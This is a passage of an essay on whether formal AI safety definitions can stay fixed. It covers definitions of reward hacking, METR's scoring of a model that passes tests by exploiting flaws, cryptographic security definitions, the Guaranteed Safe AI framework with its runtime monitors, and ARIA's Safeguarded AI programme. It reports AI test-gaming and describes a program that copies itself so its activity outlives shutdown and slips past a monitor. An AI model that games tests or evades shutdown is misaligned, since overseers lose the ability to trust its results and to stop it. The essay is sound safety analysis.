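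If the base policy chooses a, b and c equally often, its average true reward is 4/3, and the correlation between the two rewards is 13/14, or about 0.93. The policy that maximizes the proxy earns a true reward of 3, so there is no reward hacking. If we add an action d with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −5, the correlation remains 13/14 because the base policy never chooses d. But the policy that maximizes the proxy now chooses d and earns −5, which is worse than 4/3, so it is reward hacking. This case seems much closer to what engineers worry about.

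The requirement of correlation is a kind of monster-barring, because it means a reward unrelated to the goal was never a proxy. But it also fits how people design rewards, which is a better reason for it than excluding awkward examples. The comparison with a base policy is more open to question. If the base policy is poor, a system could do slightly better than it by exploiting faults in the proxy, and this would not count as reward hacking even if an honest policy would have done far better.

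Both definitions remain in use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the one by Laidlaw and colleagues for its theorem and notes that it is less strict than the earlier one. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) cites Skalse and colleagues for the formal definition but sorts actual behaviour into six informal categories, including interfering directly with the reward mechanism and exploiting bugs in the environment.

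### Scoring a model that cheats

The definitions by Skalse and colleagues and by Laidlaw and colleagues concern a policy's average reward, but people who test AI models have to judge individual attempts. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. It did not consider these figures robust.

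Suppose a model passes a task's automatic test by exploiting a flaw in the test. An evaluator can count the attempt as a success, which accepts the awkward case and keeps "passing the test" as the definition of success. The evaluator can also count it as a failure on the grounds that it was never a solution, which is monster-barring, or exclude it and score only the remaining attempts, which is exception-barring. If cheating is common, these choices produce very different time horizons, and counting it as a success can only make the horizon longer than counting it as a failure. METR's highest figure is more than twenty times its lowest, and two evaluators who agreed about everything the model did could still arrive at these two figures.

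## Can a formal safety definition stay fixed?

Researchers have revised or replaced the leading definitions of causation, harm and reward hacking within a few years of proposing them. Turing's definition of computability, by contrast, has lasted ninety years. There are some reasons to think a safety definition could last as Turing's has.

A formal definition settles every case that its model can describe. For example, a theorem that a program halts when told to still holds after someone discovers that the program can copy itself, and anyone who wants to cover copies can write a second definition under another name. But the theorem does not help operators who wanted to be able to shut the system down.

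A better reason is that some definitions have kept giving people what they wanted while others tried hard to defeat them. Cryptography is the best place to look for examples, because attackers deliberately search for awkward cases.

### Semantic security

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of security for such schemes, called semantic security. A scheme is semantically secure if an attacker with realistic computing power can learn almost nothing about a message from its encrypted form beyond what they could work out without it.

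An equivalent definition describes a game. The attacker picks two messages, a coin toss decides which one is encrypted, and the attacker guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power guesses right noticeably more than half the time. Any scheme that always encrypts a message in the same way fails, because the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matches. The basic form of RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, fails for this reason, so Goldwasser and Micali overturned the classification of a familiar case, as Carnap's zoologists did.

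Goldwasser and Micali also gave a scheme that meets the definition and encrypts a single 0 or 1. The receiver picks two secret prime numbers and publishes their product. In practice the primes have hundreds of digits, but this example uses 7 and 11, whose product is 77. To send 0, the sender squares a random number and transmits the remainder after dividing by 77. To send 1, the sender transmits 77 minus that remainder. If the random number is 10, its square is 100, so the sender transmits 23 for 0 or 54 for 1. The receiver divides the transmitted number by 7. Square numbers leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4, so 23, which leaves 2, means 0, and 54, which leaves 5, means 1. Nobody knows a fast way to tell which bit was sent without the secret primes, and Goldwasser and Micali proved that their scheme is semantically secure if no such method exists.

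### Attackers who can request decryptions

The attacker in this definition never sees the receiver decrypt anything. Suppose an attacker intercepts the number 23 and can persuade the receiver to decrypt any other number. The attacker subtracts 23 from 77 and asks the receiver to decrypt 54. The receiver answers 1, so the intercepted message was 0. The attack succeeds although the theorem is true, because the definition does not cover attackers who can make such requests.

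Cryptographers noticed this without waiting for a real attack. In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung defined security against an attacker who can request decryptions until the target ciphertext (encrypted message) arrives. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the attacker continue afterwards, requesting decryptions of anything except the target. This is now the usual meaning of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. The first schemes proven secure in this sense were too slow for practical use.

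In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher published an attack on SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic. A browser padded a secret number so that it began with a fixed pattern, encrypted the result with RSA, and sent it to the server. Some servers returned a specific error message when a decrypted number lacked the pattern, so an attacker could learn from each request whether the pattern was there. An attacker can also alter an RSA ciphertext so that it decrypts to a chosen multiple of the padded number.

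In a simplified version of the attack, the server keeps only remainders on division by 1,000 and accepts numbers from 200 to 299. The attacker alters the ciphertext so that it decrypts to 5 times the secret. The secret is between 200 and 299, so this product is between 1,000 and 1,495, and the server accepts its remainder only if the secret is between 240 and 259. If the server accepts, the attacker has narrowed 100 possibilities to 20. Other multiples narrow the range further. With real keys, about a million requests were enough to recover the secret.

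The attack showed that attackers can get answers from the receiver in practice, seven years after Rackoff and Simon had defined security against such attackers. It did not refute a theorem, since nobody had proved this padding secure under either definition.

The standard for RSA encryption then recommended a different padding, called OAEP, which Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had designed in 1994 with a proof of security. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof, and other cryptographers closed it using a special property of RSA. In the same year James Manger showed that a careless implementation of OAEP could again reveal secrets through its error messages after about a thousand requests. The definition did not need to change, because it already covered attackers who request decryptions, but the mathematical model of the scheme did not include error messages. Bleichenbacher's attack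 still worked on some major websites in 2017.

### Whether the old definition was wrong

Cryptographers still use semantic security, and for some purposes the stronger definition would be a mistake. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets someone calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In the scheme above, anyone can subtract a ciphertext from 77 to turn an encrypted 0 into an encrypted 1, or the reverse, without knowing which it was. An attacker who can request decryptions can always exploit such a feature, so no scheme with it can meet the stronger definition. In this sense cryptographers added a new definition without correcting the old one. In 1998 Bellare and Rogaway, with Anand Desai and David Pointcheval, worked out which of the main definitions imply which others.

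On the other hand, people who choose a general-purpose scheme for a server now usually expect security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. If semantic security was meant to define "secure" for them, it was inadequate. The history resembles that of "prime", where mathematicians kept both conditions and moved the word from one to the other.

The stronger definition also has an awkward case. Suppose a scheme meets it, and we add to each ciphertext a final bit that decryption ignores. An attacker can change this bit, ask for the decryption of the result, which counts as a different ciphertext, and read the message. The altered scheme therefore fails the definition, although the extra bit does not make any message easier to read in practice. In 2003 Ran Canetti, Hugo Krawczyk and Jesper Nielsen proposed a more relaxed definition that admits schemes like this one.

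These revisions were fairly orderly because they mostly concerned what the attacker may do, which cryptographers could write down as a list of permitted requests. Cryptographers also considered more than one goal for the attacker, but they could state each goal exactly. In 1991 Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor defined non-malleability, which requires that an attacker be unable to turn a ciphertext into one for a related message. Anyone can do this with Goldwasser and Micali's scheme. The 1998 comparison proved that non-malleability is equivalent to the earlier goal when the attacker can request decryptions throughout. People who define harm, by contrast, still disagree about what should count as harm, as with the officer who leaves the soldier to drown.

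### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for safety definitions is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Its 17 authors include Joseph Halpern, who revised the definition of causation several times. They argue that tests cannot give enough assurance about powerful AI systems, because testers may miss serious failures. For example, ChatGPT was evaluated for months, but users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release.

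Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification (their term for a safety definition) describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Someone could then rely on the guarantee without understanding how the AI system works inside.

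The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model, and Dalrymple and his co-authors calculate how much errors in the model weaken it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps justifies a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million gives a confidence of 99.9 per cent, but a rate of one in a thousand gives only about 37 per cent.

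They also grade specifications, from level 0, meaning no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Engineers already write specifications for limited properties, such as collision avoidance in robots. They acknowledge that the task is much harder in open-ended settings. They call "harm" a vague predicate and give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether its advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts all over the world. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

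Another weakness of the framework is that its world model depends on its specification. The model has to include all future effects relevant to the specification, in as much detail as the specification requires. So if the specification doesn't mention copies of a program, the model doesn't need to include them. An omission in the definition can therefore lead to an omission in the world model, which the proof won't reveal.

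### Words that describe the world

Waismann's exemption for mathematics was not meant to cover words like "harm". Putting such a word into a formal language fixes how its symbol relates to other symbols, but someone still has to decide which events the symbol stands for. One of the paper's examples is a household robot that must work without harming people. Suppose its specification rules out injuries, and the robot fetches everything its owner asks for until the owner's legs grow too weak for the stairs. Each errand was harmless and requested, but the ordinary use of "harm" does not clearly settle whether the errands together harmed the owner.

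Like "mother", "shut down" rests on the kind of assumption Shapiro and Roberts described, that certain things go together. The term worked well while a program's halting meant that its activity had ended, but a program that copies itself can halt while its copies continue that activity. The argument does not need Waismann's doubtful claim about endless descriptions.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes a more practical version of this objection. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of that risk. He also doubts that people can define some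 of the threats at all. For example, it is unclear whether a genuine photograph counts as misinformation when it misleads because someone presents it out of context.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, complains that the framework has only moved the problem, since somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

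*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's co-authors, accepts that every guarantee is about a model but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. An engineer who cannot predict a temperature may still establish that it will stay below 50 degrees. Definitions can be cautious in the same way. One can specify a region of clearly acceptable situations, rather than define harm, and require the system to stay inside it, so that all the disputed cases lie outside.

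This is a good reply where such a region exists, but it has the same two weaknesses as Legendre's restriction to convex polyhedra. It excludes harmless cases, as he excluded the dented cube, and the region that looks safe may still contain an awkward case, as his contained the cylinder.

DNA synthesis illustrates both weaknesses. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years. The reply proposes a much easier test, checking whether any protein in the virus can help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone. The author admits that the test would also rule out some useful gene therapies. But Dickson had also mentioned that someone could do harm by inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Such a sequence needs no protein for entering cells, so it could pass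 the test. The test may well be a sound definition of "cannot infect by itself", but it does not establish that a sequence is harmless.

### Systems that search for the gap

Lhuilier found his hollow cube more or less by luck, through a friend's mineral collection. A capable AI system may find awkward cases much more often, because it searches for whatever scores best. Suppose one permitted plan in a million does damage that nobody thought to exclude. A system that picked permitted plans at random would hardly ever choose it, but one that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose it every time if the damage gives it the top score.

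Dalrymple and his co-authors make the same point about proxies for harm, which may fail, as in reward hacking, once a system optimizes for them. A specification may therefore have to be very accurate if the system is good at planning. This is a stronger reason to expect revision than open texture alone. A person could use an open-textured word like "cat" for a lifetime without having to revise it, because giant cats do not turn up.

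The paper suggests one reply, which is to have AI systems generate cases in which two candidate specifications give different answers, as two definitions of "sorted" do for a list containing NaN. People can then decide these cases before deployment. This should catch many omissions, but it would miss any that both specifications share. For example, if nobody had thought of copies, neither specification would mention them.

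The co-author's reply offers another defence, which is to give the system fewer answers to choose from. If the verifier also proves that only one solution meets the specification, the AI system can only give that solution or decline, and it cannot hide anything in its choice. For example, there is only one correct way to sort a list of whole numbers. If there are 1,000 acceptable answers, the choice among them can carry about 10 bits of information, and the verifier can at least put a limit on that amount. Most practical tasks, such as planning deliveries, have many acceptable answers, so the protection is weaker for them.

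### Excluded cases that still occur

When Lakatos's teacher restricted Euler's formula to simple polyhedra, the picture frame was no longer a counterexample, and leaving it out did no harm. But if engineers restrict a proof about a self-driving car to dry roads, the car may still meet ice, and the proof does not cover what happens then. Verified software has failed in a similar way. Dalrymple et al. report that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs took for granted.

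Monster-barring and exception-barring are therefore riskier for engineers than for mathematicians, unless something guards the boundary of the safe class. The framework's proposed safeguard is a runtime monitor, which compares what the system observes with what the world model predicts and switches to a more cautious system when they diverge. The suggested design for a self-driving car has a full set of rules for the situations that the engineers modelled and a smaller set of essential rules for all others.

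The co-author's reply describes a related design with two controllers, one advanced and one simple. The verifier only has to prove, a couple of steps ahead, that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the checks come every tenth of a second, the car covers 4 metres in two steps, so the brakes must take over once an obstacle is 44 metres away. The advanced controller can be arbitrarily complicated because the proof only covers braking.

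Both designs work well when the world departs from the model, but they help less when the definition has a gap. A program that copies itself before halting may behave exactly as the model predicts, in which case the monitor will detect no divergence. The second design also needs a state that everyone accepts as safe. A stationary car is usually in such a state, but an aircraft in flight needs something more complicated.

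### What a redrawn definition costs

If engineers have to change a safety definition, which proofs they must redo depends on whether they narrow or widen it. If they narrow it, theorems about everything that met the old definition still hold for everything that meets the new one, but a proof that a particular system met the old definition doesn't show that it meets the new one. If they widen it, systems proven to meet the old definition also meet the new one, but theorems about everything that met the old definition may fail for the newly included systems.

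| Change | Theorems about everything that meets the definition | Proofs that a particular thing meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower, such as security against chosen-ciphertext attacks in place of semantic security | Still hold | Need new proofs, and some fail |
| Wider, such as counting the picture frame as a polyhedron | Need checking, and some fail | Still hold |

A protocol that is provably secure with any semantically secure encryption is also secure with encryption that meets the stronger definition. But each encryption scheme needs a new proof that it meets that definition, and Goldwasser and Micali's scheme does not meet it. Similarly, if engineers extend their definition of shutdown to copies, whatever they had deduced from the program's halting still holds, but they need a new proof that the program meets the definition. Mathematicians who counted the frame as a polyhedron had the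 opposite task, since they did not have to reconsider whether a cube is a polyhedron but had to re-examine every theorem that relied on Euler's formula. Lakatos made this re-examination part of his method. In the steps that *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* quotes, mathematicians look for the new concept in proofs of other theorems and check the consequences they had accepted from the refuted conjecture.

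The table also shows when an impossibility theorem will push people to change a definition. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. They prove that the three are incompatible. The result also holds under any stricter definition of safety, so avoiding it requires loosening one of the definitions, for instance by tolerating occasional errors. A separate reason to revise the definition of safety is that a system that gives accurate instructions for making a poison satisfies it.

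Easwaran's work on proof explains why a change often requires less rework than it seems to. He distinguishes two kinds of objection. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a conclusion is false, such as the frame in the case of Euler's formula. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think an argument doesn't support its conclusion, such as a counterexample to one of its steps. A proof is convertible if people can turn rebutting defeaters into undercutting ones. The frame, for example, leads mathematicians to the first step of Cauchy's proof, which they can repair while leaving the other steps alone.

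Zayton applies this to open texture. Whenever people sharpen a concept, they have to reappraise the proofs that use it, and convertible proofs make that reappraisal manageable. Convertibility requires a proof to give the relevant details and not to rest on testimony or statistics. A machine-checked proof easily satisfies the first requirement, since it contains every step and the proof assistant marks those that no longer work. The proof for OAEP was detailed enough that Shoup could point to the faulty inference, and his colleagues could add the property of RSA that repaired it. But finding the broken step does not guarantee a repair, and sometimes, as with Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the system itself has to change.

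Evidence from testing is harder to reuse than a proof when the definition of safety changes. Dalrymple and his co-authors mention an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without an intervention, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles under the same conditions. If the engineers then decide that safe driving also means not provoking other drivers into collisions, the old record has no step they can repair, and they would have to drive the miles again unless they had kept detailed logs.

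Mathematicians can wait years for proofs to be redone, but a deployed system may be in use during that time. The 2024 paper suggests deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. That would limit how long a system can run under a definition people no longer trust, though engineers would have to repeat the verification each time.

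### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has run since mid-2024. Its original aims were to fund a team to adapt AI models to the framework and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

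In November 2025 the programme changed direction. Dalrymple said in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so a specialized team was no longer worth funding. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

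The second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), sets out the new plan. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and according to ARIA, Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. The plan moves £18 million from adapting models to building open-source tools for modelling and proof, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA is still accepting proposals for a few more projects in quarterly rounds, and the current round closes on 31 October 2026.

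The programme attributes the change to the pace of AI, and nothing in the thesis suggests that "harm" proved too hard to define. However, definitions have held up relatively well in cybersecurity. Ammann points to an earlier American project in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a manned helicopter. In a reply to critics, the co-author had already excluded chatbots from the framework's scope, arguing that natural language is too open a domain for formal safety specifications.

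Dickson had granted that AI would help with proofs, but argued that modelling and specification were the harder part. The new thesis is close to his view. It predicts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. It therefore includes plans for tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and for ways to let the people affected deliberate about which risks are acceptable. The tools would also keep models and specifications under version control, so that teams can revise them as they learn more.
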